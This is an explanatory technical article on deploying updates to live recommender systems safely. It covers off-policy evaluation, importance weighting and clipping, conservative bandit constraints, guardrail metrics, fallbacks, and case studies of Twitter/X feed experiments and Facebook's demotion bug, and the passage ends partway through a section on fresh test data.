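# Fallback policies and incremental updates in live recommender systems

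## How a live recommender learns and how an update can go wrong

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a collection too large to browse, such as videos on a home page, products in a shop, or posts in a feed. A live recommender makes these choices for real users and learns from how they respond. Engineers often retrain or replace its models, and any new version can serve people worse than the one it replaces. Platforms try to limit that risk by testing before release, restricting how much can change at once, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. The way the system chooses items and the source of its training data help explain why platforms need several safeguards.

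### From a billion items to one screen

No platform can run its best model on every item in a large catalogue while a page loads, so most narrow the choice in stages, which engineers call a cascade. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, gives typical proportions. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from about a billion items, pre-ranking cuts them to hundreds using a score that takes little compute, and ranking orders those with a heavier model that also accounts for how user and item fit together. The whole sequence takes a few hundred milliseconds. *GRank* (2025) lists re-ranking as a fourth stage, which adjusts the finished list as a whole. *Recommender systems*, an engineering post by the design company Canva, gives an example of why this is needed, in which the templates in a row can each score well but still make a poor row because they differ only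 in size.

A policy is the rule by which the recommender chooses, usually with some randomness. In the notation that Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, uses, $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in context $x$. The context describes the user and the situation; the action is an item or a whole list. Each stage has a policy of its own, and what the user sees depends on all of them together. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) writes the combination for two stages as

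$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{A} p(A \mid x)\, q(a \mid A, x),$$

where $p$ is the probability that retrieval produces the candidate set $A$, and $q$ is the probability that the ranker then picks item $a$ from it. If retrieval includes a certain video in half of its sets, and the ranker picks the video from one in five of those, the user sees it on 10% of requests. If retrieval never includes it, the ranker's opinion of it is irrelevant.

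This dependence makes retrieval updates hard to judge in isolation. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, describes a marketplace whose current retrieval model surfaces popular items and does well on retrieval metrics, while a challenger surfaces rarer items that lead to better engagement once the ranker has ordered them. A team that compares the two only on retrieval metrics can keep the wrong model. Chapagain proves that, in the worst case, this mistake loses all of the available reward.

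Some recent designs make the stages less separate. ByteDance's system keeps the cascade but runs three stages as tasks of one jointly trained network, while OneRec, an alternative discussed in the same paper, replaces the cascade with a single generative model. A fault in a shared network can affect every stage at once. An update can also happen without training. *OneTrans-V2* has a setting that operators can change online to steer retrieval towards a different business objective, and for safety purposes, changing it counts as introducing a new policy.

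### The loop from choices to training data

A reward is the number the platform assigns to a user's response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or the amount of a purchase. The policy value $V(\pi)$ is the average reward per request that policy $\pi$ would earn if it were live. For policies that show a ranked list, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) defines the value as the expected sum of rewards over the list.

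The platform observes rewards, such as clicks, only for the items it showed, so the model's choices determine the records from which the next model learns. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an ML model feedback loop and notes that it exists only if the new training data depend on the decision taken. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models the cycle step by step. A scoring function rates the items for each user, the system recommends the highest-scoring ones, users choose from that list or from items they already know, and the system retrains on those choices.

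*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated such a cycle in an artificial online shop. Individual shoppers came to buy a broader range of items, while purchases overall generally concentrated on a small set. It is unclear how large either effect would be on a real platform, but the mechanism matters more here. A policy that wrongly leaves an item out of its recommendations also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

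The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the policy that was live when the platform collected its data. Often it is also the baseline, meaning the policy that the team trusts enough to compare against and return to. A candidate policy is a newly learned one that the team has not yet fully released. Off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate's value from the logging policy's data, and its basic tool is the importance weight:

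$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}.$$

If the candidate would show an item four times as often as the logging policy did, each logged click on that item counts four times. Averaging the weighted rewards over all $n$ logged requests gives the estimate

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

The estimate is right on average if the logging policy had some chance of showing each item that the candidate policy might show. But it is noisy, and Jeunen finds in simulations that it gets worse the more the two policies differ.

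A deterministic logging policy, which always shows its top-scoring item, violates that condition. Its log contains no rewards for the other items, and collecting more data with the same policy does not help. The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item other than the apparent best to learn about it. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe a simple version used for ad offers at Adobe. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the system shows the offer with the highest predicted reward, and it divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. Exploration can mean worse recommendations for real people, and, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out, a firm wants their experience to be good during data collection too.

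An A/B test avoids the reweighting by randomly assigning users to the current version or the new one and comparing their behaviour over the same period. This measures the new version directly, but it exposes people to that version. Teams usually watch guardrail metrics alongside the main one. These are quantities, such as loading time or the rate at which users hide posts, that the change is not meant to improve but must not worsen by more than a stated tolerance.

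### A feed with a floor

Consider a feed that answers 1,000,000 requests a day and shows one item per request. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so the policy value is simply the click rate. The baseline earns 5.00%, or 50,000 clicks a day. The team permits a relative loss of 2%, which puts the floor at

$$5.00\% \times (1 - 0.02) = 4.90\%.$$

At the floor, the feed gets 49,000 clicks a day, so the permitted loss is 1,000 clicks. The word "relative" matters because a loss of two percentage points would allow the click rate to fall to 3.00%. This feed is the running example, and its margin of 0.1 percentage points turns out to be narrow.

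### How an update fails

Rarely shown items are the weak spot of any estimate from logged data. Suppose that the feed has 51 items to choose from and explores with $\varepsilon = 5\%$. An item that is never the apparent favourite then appears with probability 0.1%, or 1,000 times a day. A candidate would show this item on 10% of requests, which gives each click on it a weight of 100. Suppose further that users really click on it 3.8% of the time and that the candidate's other choices earn 5.00%. The candidate is then worth

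$$0.9 \times 5.00\% + 0.1 \times 3.8\% = 4.88\%,$$

which is below the floor. The day's log should contain 38 clicks on the item. If it contains 41, the estimate rises to 4.91% (taking the other 90% of requests as exactly measured) and the candidate passes. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about six in either direction. A team that compares many candidates and takes the highest estimate makes things worse, since it tends to select the lucky ones. Chapagain accordingly treats a high estimated value that rests on thin coverage as a warning about deployment.

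Corrupted input data can harm a model even where coverage is good. If a change to the app makes some phones record each tap twice, the next model will overrate whatever those users saw. It may still pass an offline test on the same log, because the double taps inflate the test results as well. According to slides from a 2021 Google talk, published by USENIX, a computing-systems research association, machine-learning pipelines may depend on one another and share feature data. One broken table can therefore harm several models.

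Sometimes the data are correct but the users have changed. Theocharous and colleagues note that standard methods usually assume a stable environment, although trends and seasons always affect marketing. A model trained on December's gift shopping serves customers who want different things in January. Such a shift also makes a new version harder to evaluate. If the click rate falls to 4.85% for every version after the holidays, a new version released that week appears to have fallen below the floor, even though it may be no worse than the baseline. Only a comparison with the baseline over the same days can show whether the new version or the season caused the drop.

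A reward can also fail to capture what the platform cares about. Theocharous and colleagues contrast click rate, which divides clicks by visits, with what they call lifetime value, which divides clicks by visitors. If one policy draws 10 clicks from 100 visitors who come once each, and another draws 20 clicks from 100 visitors who come four times each, the first has the higher click rate (10% against 5%) but half as many clicks per visitor. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a car maker's website that offers its discount immediately, when a slower approach would have brought people back and sold more. An update that fails in this way looks like a success on the main metric, so more data and a more accurate estimate of that metric don't protect against it.

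Finally, the system that serves a policy can break even when the policy is sound. On 17 February 2026, YouTube's home page and other feeds stopped showing videos. Direct links to videos still loaded, according to The Tech Portal's *YouTube recommendation glitch disrupts users worldwide before services restored* (2026), and full service took nearly three hours to return. Reuters' *Was YouTube down for you?* (2026) reports that the company blamed an issue with its recommendation system, but gives no root cause. Whether an update triggered the fault is not public.

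The symptoms of a failure can be a poor guide to its cause. In January 2026, a power outage at a data centre led TikTok to show users in the United States odd recommendations and old videos, according to VICE's *TikTok's New U.S.-Owned Operation Is Already Having Problems* (2026). A bad model could have produced the same symptoms. In February 2025, Instagram's Reels feed showed some users videos of people being beaten or killed. Meta apologised for an "error" but did not explain it (Duffy, *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*), and any of several failures could have produced those recommendations.

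The most common kind of failure depends on what one counts. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They found that most came more from the difficulty of running a system across many machines and had little to do with machine learning. Canva names data drift, in which current data gradually departs from the training data, as the most common failure of models in production. I don't think these claims conflict, because a drifting model can give poor results for weeks without causing an outage.

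### Two terms with more than one meaning

Engineers use "fallback" for three different things:

- For one request, the system replaces a missing, late or invalid result with something safe. Canva shows templates chosen by language, region and device when its personalised model returns nothing. In the same spirit, *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system at the shopping platform Taobao that returns to the standard production settings for any request whose personalised settings fail a check.
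- For one exploratory choice, the learning algorithm shows the baseline's item because trying an uncertain one could exceed the permitted loss. Nothing has broken. Algorithms known as conservative bandits work this way.
- For a whole model version, the team withdraws the release for everyone. It can roll back, which means restoring the earlier version, or switch the model off and serve generic results. Canva prefers a rollback because users keep some personalisation, but an earlier version is no help when the servers have simply run out of capacity.

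"Incremental update" can mean a small permitted change in behaviour, where the new policy's probabilities stay close to the old one's, or incremental training, where engineers continue to train the current model on fresh data instead of starting from scratch. Neither implies the other. An hour of further training on corrupted clicks can change what millions of people see, and a model trained from scratch on a year of data can recommend almost the same items as before.

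### The order of the work

For the feed with the 4.90% floor, a team would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the baseline, the metrics and the permitted loss.
2. Estimate the candidate's value from logged data, before any user sees it.
3. Limit how far the update may move the policy from the baseline.
4. Build the fallback into the serving system, since no estimate from old logs can rule out a server fault.
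5. Release the candidate to a canary, a small share of live traffic, and enlarge that share under a rule for when to stop.
6. Explore on live traffic within a budget for lost clicks.
7. Retrain as new data arrive, and decide when a released version has to be rolled back.

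## Choosing the baseline, the metrics and the permitted loss

A team can compare candidates with one policy and fall back to another when a candidate fails. For example, engineers can judge a new model against last week's model but plan to show a list of popular items if the model's servers go down.

### Which policy to trust

The usual baseline is the current production model. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes such a policy as well tested and reliable, though often not the best available. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) notes that a strategy already in use has produced a large amount of data, so a team can estimate its reward accurately. The drawback is that the production model keeps changing. If each release becomes the baseline for the next, every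 release can perform slightly worse than the one before it, and the losses add up.

Using the last approved version as the baseline avoids this. The team reviews that version and freezes it as the reference until the next review. But a frozen model becomes outdated. One trained in October has no data on items added in November, so by December a mediocre candidate may beat it easily.

Simpler baselines have fewer parts that can break:

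- A popularity list needs no information about the user, and the platform can compute it in advance. It does depend on the click log, though, so double-counted taps would distort it just as they distort a model.
- A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts that a person follows. It uses no clicks and no learned model, so neither bad click data nor a failed training run can change its order. It makes little sense for a shop, and it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.
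- Hand-written rules, such as Canva's choice of templates by language, region and device, are open to inspection. An engineer can read them and predict what they will do. Somebody has to keep them up to date.

The discussion so far concerns faults, but a simple baseline that is very unlikely to break may still serve people badly, or serve them well on one measure and badly on another.

### The chronological feed on Twitter

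*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares two rankings that Twitter, now X, offered its users in February 2023. One ordered tweets by how likely the user was to respond to them, for example by replying or watching a video, and the other was chronological.

The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed in random order. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

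Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers about the chronological tweets varied. Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments, which the paper cites, found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

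Whether the chronological feed or the engagement ranking is the safe baseline therefore depends on the metric. A team that bounded only time spent would reject the chronological feed, while one that bounded hostility, or satisfaction with political posts, would reject the engagement ranking. If a team uses the production model as its baseline, a candidate that spreads as much anger as that model will pass, because it is no worse than the baseline.

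Milli and colleagues also tried a third ranking, which reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side, so this ranking also has a drawback.

The study has limits that matter when choosing a baseline. It compared what the two rankings would show at one moment and did not assign anyone a feed to use for weeks. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that a ranking has shown them.

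Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured that last effect. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among users previously on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted opinions on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

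The likely reason is that people followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues checked what a chronological feed would contain for the people they had moved to the algorithm. It had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological setting. The researchers can't rule out that people who choose different settings also react differently. Still, a team that plans to fall back on a chronological feed should expect the failed policy to have already altered it.

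### Four meanings of "no worse than the baseline"

Once the team has a baseline, it has to define "no worse". Let $\mu_s$ be the expected reward of what the system shows at request $s$, and $b_s$ the expected reward of what the baseline would have shown at the same request. The permitted loss is $\alpha$, which is 0.02 for the feed in the running example.

**Cumulative, at every moment.** Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that the total reward so far never falls below the permitted share of the baseline's total:

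$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_s \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} b_s \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each request that the baseline serves adds $0.02 \times 5\% = 0.001$ clicks to the budget, so a full day on the baseline adds 1,000. A learning algorithm can later use this budget to try uncertain items.

**Cumulative, at checkpoints.** Garcelon and colleagues consider this version more realistic, since a manager may look at the results only every few days. The inequality stays the same but has to hold only at $t = T, 2T, 3T, \dots$, where $T$ is the number of requests between checks. The system can therefore recover from a bad stretch before the next check.

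**Every round.** Moradipari and colleagues apply the floor to each choice separately:

$$\mu_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, b_t \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

Adding these inequalities gives the cumulative one, so a system that satisfies the floor in every round also satisfies the cumulative floor, but the reverse does not hold. Moradipari and colleagues consider a recommender that should never show anyone something they would strongly dislike, however good its past recommendations have been.

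**High probability, for each release.** The team never knows a candidate's true value, only an estimate of it. It can therefore require that its release procedure be right most of the time. If $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th policy that it releases and $\pi_b$ is the baseline, the condition is

$$\Pr\big[\,V(\pi_k) \ge (1-\alpha)\,V(\pi_b)\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta \qquad \text{for each } k,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%.

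A month on the example feed shows how far the first three can disagree. Suppose that the feed earns 5.0% on thirty days and 4.5% on one. The average is

$$\frac{30 \times 5.0\% + 4.5\%}{31} = 4.98\%,$$

which is comfortably above the floor of 4.90%. The verdict depends on the form of the constraint and, in one case, on when the bad day falls.

| Constraint | Bad day comes last | Bad day comes first |
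|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, at every moment | Passes | Fails on day 1 |
| Cumulative, checked on day 31 only | Passes | Passes |
| Every day | Fails | Fails |

The cumulative form allows larger losses the longer the system has performed well. Thirty good days build up a surplus of 30,000 clicks. A day at 4.5% brings in 45,000 clicks, 4,000 short of the floor, so the feed could then run at 4.5% for a week without breaking the constraint. This suits a company that worries about total revenue, but people who open the app that week get worse recommendations. A team that adopts a cumulative limit would benefit from adding a daily one, which can be looser.

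Under the fourth form, the risk of error accumulates over releases. If a team releases once a week, and each release has an independent 5% chance of being below the floor, the team has about a 93% chance ($1 - 0.95^{52}$) of at least one bad release in a year. To keep the risk for the whole year under 5%, the team would have to accept only about 0.1% per release. Wu and colleagues instead apply their 1 − δ to the entire run, which is a much stronger guarantee for the same δ. The fourth form also doesn't limit how far below the floor a release can fall.

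### Where the floor sits and how wide the margin is

All four conditions concern expected rewards, while a dashboard shows counted clicks, which also vary by chance. Over a full day this matters little for the example feed, because chance typically moves the total by about 220 clicks and the margin is 1,000. It matters much more over an hour. At an even rate of traffic, the baseline collects about 2,080 clicks an hour, chance typically moves that by about 45, and the margin is only 42. An alarm set at 4.90% would go off in roughly one hour out of six even if nothing were wrong. A team that wants an hourly alarm needs either to widen the hourly margin or to wait for several bad hours in a row before acting.

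The floor also has to move with the baseline, or a seasonal dip such as the fall to 4.85% after the holidays would put the baseline itself below the floor. The formulas avoid this by using $b_s$, the baseline's reward on the same requests, which would put the January floor at 4.75%. Wu and colleagues first assume that the baseline's reward is known, which they consider reasonable for a long-used default, and then show how to drop the assumption. On a platform with strong seasons, a small group of users who still receive the baseline gives a much better estimate of its current reward than old records do.

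The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how much loss a company can tolerate and how small a loss it can measure. In Wu and colleagues' introductory example, a fictional company can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The feed's 2% limit is much stricter, but a candidate exactly at the floor for a year would still lose 365,000 clicks. A tighter limit is harder to check because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests. A team that halves the permitted loss therefore needs about four times as much data to verify it with the same confidence. If the team can't collect that much data during the test, the limit offers no protection.

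A strict limit can also slow learning. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the constraint adds less to the reward lost during learning when it is checked less often. But Wu and colleagues find that, in the worst case, checking only at the end gives no better guarantee on that loss than checking at every moment. The gain from less frequent checking therefore depends on the problem and isn't guaranteed.

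### Which metrics to bound

Platforms broadly aim to keep people entertained so that they stay and see more advertisements. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that this aim does not help a platform decide which post to show a given user next. Platforms therefore optimise something they can count, and guardrails have to cover what that measure leaves out.

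Engagement, the obvious metric, combines behaviours that mean different things. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked American X users about their personal values and measured which values appeared in the posts they responded to. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their own values. For replies the match was close to zero, and for Democrats it was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. According to documentation cited in the paper, X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A model that provokes more arguments could therefore raise a score weighted this way while people enjoy the feed less. The engagement records came from only 149 participants and the researchers did not test the cause, but tracking likes, reposts,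 replies and hides separately takes little extra work.

Satisfaction surveys ask people directly, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve retention. But surveys yield few answers. If one request in a thousand on the example feed led to a completed survey, the team would have 1,000 answers a day, too few to detect a small decline quickly.

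Exposure to harmful content needs its own limit because an increase in it may also increase clicks. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike it. Harmful views may also be too few to change the click rate much. Suppose that 1,000 of the feed's daily requests show a harmful post and that a faulty update raises this to 1,300. Even if all 300 extra views led to clicks, the click rate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points.

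Latency, the time a person waits for the page, is easier to measure, but the slowest 1% of requests are much more informative than the average, which can hide long waits. If 99% of requests take 200 milliseconds and 1% take three seconds, the average is only 228 milliseconds.

For the example feed, a first set of limits might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and all except the first would depend on the platform.

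| Metric | Failure it can reveal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per request | Weaker recommendations | At least 4.90% while the baseline earns 5.00% |
| Clicks per person, counting people who have left | People drifting away | At most 2% below the baseline over eight weeks |
| Share of "yes" answers to "Do you want to see posts like this?" | Posts that attract clicks and disappoint | At most 1 percentage point below the baseline |
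| Share of views that go to harmful posts | Broken filters or demotions | No measurable rise, and a fixed ceiling |
| Waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests | Overloaded servers | Under 800 milliseconds |

The fixed ceiling in the fourth row is there because a comparison reveals nothing when the baseline has the same fault as the candidate.

### Losses that an average hides

A permitted loss of 2% can hide a total failure for 2% of requests. If an update shows a blank screen to everyone who uses a certain language, and those people make 20,000 of the feed's 1,000,000 daily requests, the overall click rate falls from 5.00% to 4.90%, a loss of exactly 2%, so the update passes.

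The subgroup can also be half of the users. Epstein and colleagues compared each person's values with those that X's algorithm promoted, using a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the Republican figure was slightly positive. A team that looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the feed suited nobody very well, when the mismatch was mostly among Democrats.

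The remedy is to set limits for subgroups too, but small groups give noisy results. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) estimated that the recommender amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% for the far-left participants who followed them, but with only 51 such participants, the plausible range was 5.0% to 42.6%. On the example feed, a group that makes 2% of the requests produces about 1,000 clicks a day. Chance moves that count by about 31, which is more than the 20 clicks lost in a 2% drop. A limit of 10% for such a group would catch the blank screen on the first day with few false alarms. The team should also keep the list of groups short, because with fifty groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, two or three will appear to fail on a typical day.

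### Losses that come too late for the test

People who have stopped using the app make no requests, so their departure does not lower the click rate. Suppose that a candidate raises the click rate to 5.20% but drives away 1% of users every week, while the baseline keeps all of its users. At first the candidate gets 52,000 clicks a day against the baseline's 50,000, and it would win a two-week test. After four weeks it gets slightly fewer clicks than the baseline, and after six it is below the floor of 49,000, although its click rate has stayed at 5.20%.

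Counting clicks per person assigned to each version, including people who have left, shows the loss only if the test lasts long enough. Teams can therefore keep a small group on the baseline for months after a release, though that group misses any real improvement during that time.

Even a long test can miss how a ranking changes what people post. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking encourages some kinds of content, so people produce more of it, and it then also appears in chronological feeds. An A/B test that splits readers into two groups can't isolate this effect, because both groups read posts by the same people.

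### Two incidents as tests of the metrics

From October 2021 to March 2022, Facebook intermittently failed to demote posts that it had marked as harmful. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) is the main account and draws on an internal company report. Engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October but couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March. Views of accounts that Facebook had labelled repeat spreaders of misinformation rose by as much as 30%. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

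Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) and Carpenter's *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (2022) both describe Facebook as having boosted or promoted the posts. Removing a demotion could also explain the 30% rise in views, if the demotion normally cuts a post's views by 23%. Another figure, that the fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks", refers to potential exposure, not to the share of views that went to harmful posts.

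Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also said, according to The Jakarta Post (2022), that the report had "vastly overstated" the bug. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because The Verge saw an internal report and Meta answered by describing its metrics. It is also not public which measurement first alerted the engineers, or whether an automatic alarm did.

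According to the internal documents, the fault entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. A release test in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since there was little to measure. After that, the production model may have had the same fault as any candidate that engineers compared with it, in which case the comparison would have shown no difference. A fixed ceiling on harmful views could have helped, as could a direct count of how many of the posts marked for demotion were actually demoted. The count would also have pointed towards the cause, which the engineers took about five months to find.

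Meta did not explain what caused violent videos to appear in Instagram's Reels feed in February 2025, and it is unclear whether its monitoring detected the problem before users did. If the videos reached only a small share of accounts, the average rate of harmful views across Instagram might have stayed within any reasonable limit. In that case, a daily limit on such videos for each account would have been a better safeguard, provided that the system had labelled them correctly.

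## Testing a new policy on logged data before release

*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on evaluating ad rankers, describes two uses for offline tests. Engineers can catch a bad model before it reaches users, and they can save scarce A/B tests for the most promising candidates. For the example feed, the test has to use clicks logged under another policy to show that a candidate is worth at least 4.90%.

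### From one policy's clicks to another policy's value

Write $r(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The candidate's value is then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big].$$

The log does not give this average directly, because the logging policy $\pi_0$ chose the actions. But multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ changes nothing:

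$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,w\,r\,].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's actions, so we can estimate it by averaging $w_i r_i$ over the log. Dividing by $\pi_0$ works only if $\pi_0$ is above zero wherever $\pi$ is.

Suppose a feed has two items, A and B. The logging policy shows A on 80% of requests and B on 20%. Users click on A 4% of the time and on B 9% of the time, so the overall click rate is 5.00%. A candidate policy would show A on 60% of requests and B on 40%, so each click on A gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each click on B gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. A day's log of one million requests holds 32,000 clicks on A and 18,000 on B. The weighted total is 24,000 + 36,000 = 60,000 clicks, or 6.00% of requests, which is exactly the click rate the candidate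 would get.

The weights in this example average 1, as they always should, apart from chance, when the log covers every action and the probabilities are right. Some teams divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This self-normalised estimate has a small bias but is usually steadier. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) states that its variance is low even when a moderate number of weights are very large.

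Large weights make the plain estimate noisy, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The rarely shown item from earlier appears in 0.1% of the feed's logged requests. If a candidate policy would show it on 10% of requests and the logging policy's favourite on the rest, a day's 1,000,000 logged requests have an effective sample size of only about 92,000.

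### What clipping costs

Clipping replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w, c)$, so that no click counts more than $c$ times. This reduces noise but adds bias. The rare item has a weight of 100 and a true click rate of 3.8%, so it should add 0.38 percentage points to the candidate's value of 4.88%. With weights clipped at 10, it adds only 0.038 percentage points, and the estimate drops to 4.54%. The decision doesn't change, because the candidate's true value is already below the baseline. But if people clicked on the item 8% of the time, the candidate's true value would be 5.30% and the clipped estimate would be 4.58%. The team would then reject a policy that beats the baseline.

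If rewards cannot be negative, clipping biases the estimate downward, so it suits a safety test, where approving a bad policy is the more serious mistake. It is less suitable for choosing between candidates because it penalizes the one that differs most from the logging policy. If the team scores a hidden post as −1, clipping can hide harm and raise the estimate.

Choosing $c$ is awkward. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation* describes the tuning of such limits as a hard problem without good practical solutions.

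### A lower bound on the candidate's value

An estimate of 5.20% looks safe against a floor of 4.90%, but the number alone doesn't tell the team how likely the true value is to be lower. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound for this purpose at Adobe. Let $Y_i = \min(w_i r_i, c)$ be the clipped weighted reward of request $i$, with mean $\bar Y$ and sample variance $s^2$. With a single clipping level, fixed in advance, the bound is

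$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Clipping already biases the mean $\bar Y$ downward. The variance term accounts for ordinary chance and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The last term depends on the range of the data, from 0 to $c$. It is needed because $s^2$ is an estimate and can be too small when a log happens to contain few heavily weighted clicks. This term shrinks as $1/n$, so it matters mostly in small logs.

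Clipping makes the bound usable. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a standard control problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, using 100,000 simulated runs of 20 decisions each. The largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, but the largest they observed was around 316 and the average was 0.191. Their bound gave 0.154, while the same type of inequality without clipping gave −129,703, which is useless because the quantity being bounded cannot be negative.

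For the example feed, suppose that a candidate has a clipped weighted mean of 5.20%, a variance of 0.101 and weights clipped at 10, and that the team accepts a 5% chance of error. Then $\ln(2/0.05) = 3.69$, and with 500,000 logged requests the calculation is

$$0.0520 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.101 \times 3.69}{500{,}000}} - \frac{7 \times 10 \times 3.69}{3 \times 499{,}999} \approx 0.0506.$$

| Logged requests | Clipped mean | Variance term | Range term | Lower bound | Against the 4.90% floor |
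|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5.20% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 5.06% | Passes |
| 50,000 | 5.20% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 4.64% | Fails |

The candidate is the same in both rows, and it fails with 50,000 requests because the team has too little evidence. The break-even point is at about 134,000 requests. If a feed gets a million requests a day but the team can trust the logged probabilities on only 5% of them, the team collects 50,000 usable requests a day and needs almost three days to reach that point.

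The formula also assumes independent observations, but requests from the same person are not independent. A team should therefore add up each person's weighted rewards and set $n$ to the number of people. Adobe does something similar by treating a user's whole history as one observation.

Theocharous and colleagues compare the bound above with two less cautious ones: a Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average varies. They call these two "semi-safe" because each relies on a reasonable but false assumption. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data and a permitted error rate of 5%, the strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. On the example feed, a t-test with 50,000 requests gives a lower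 bound of about 4.97%, and the candidate passes. Because the choice of bound can affect whether a candidate passes, the team has to make it before seeing the results.

### Why the test needs fresh data

Training favors whatever did well in the log, and some of that was luck. If all 50 of the feed's rarely shown items have a true click rate of 3.8%, each should get about 38 clicks a day, but the luckiest will typically get about 52. Suppose a learning algorithm reacts to this noise by moving 10% of traffic to that item. The new policy's estimated click rate is 5.02% when tested on the same log, but falls to 4.88% on a fresh log, where the item gets about 38 clicks again.

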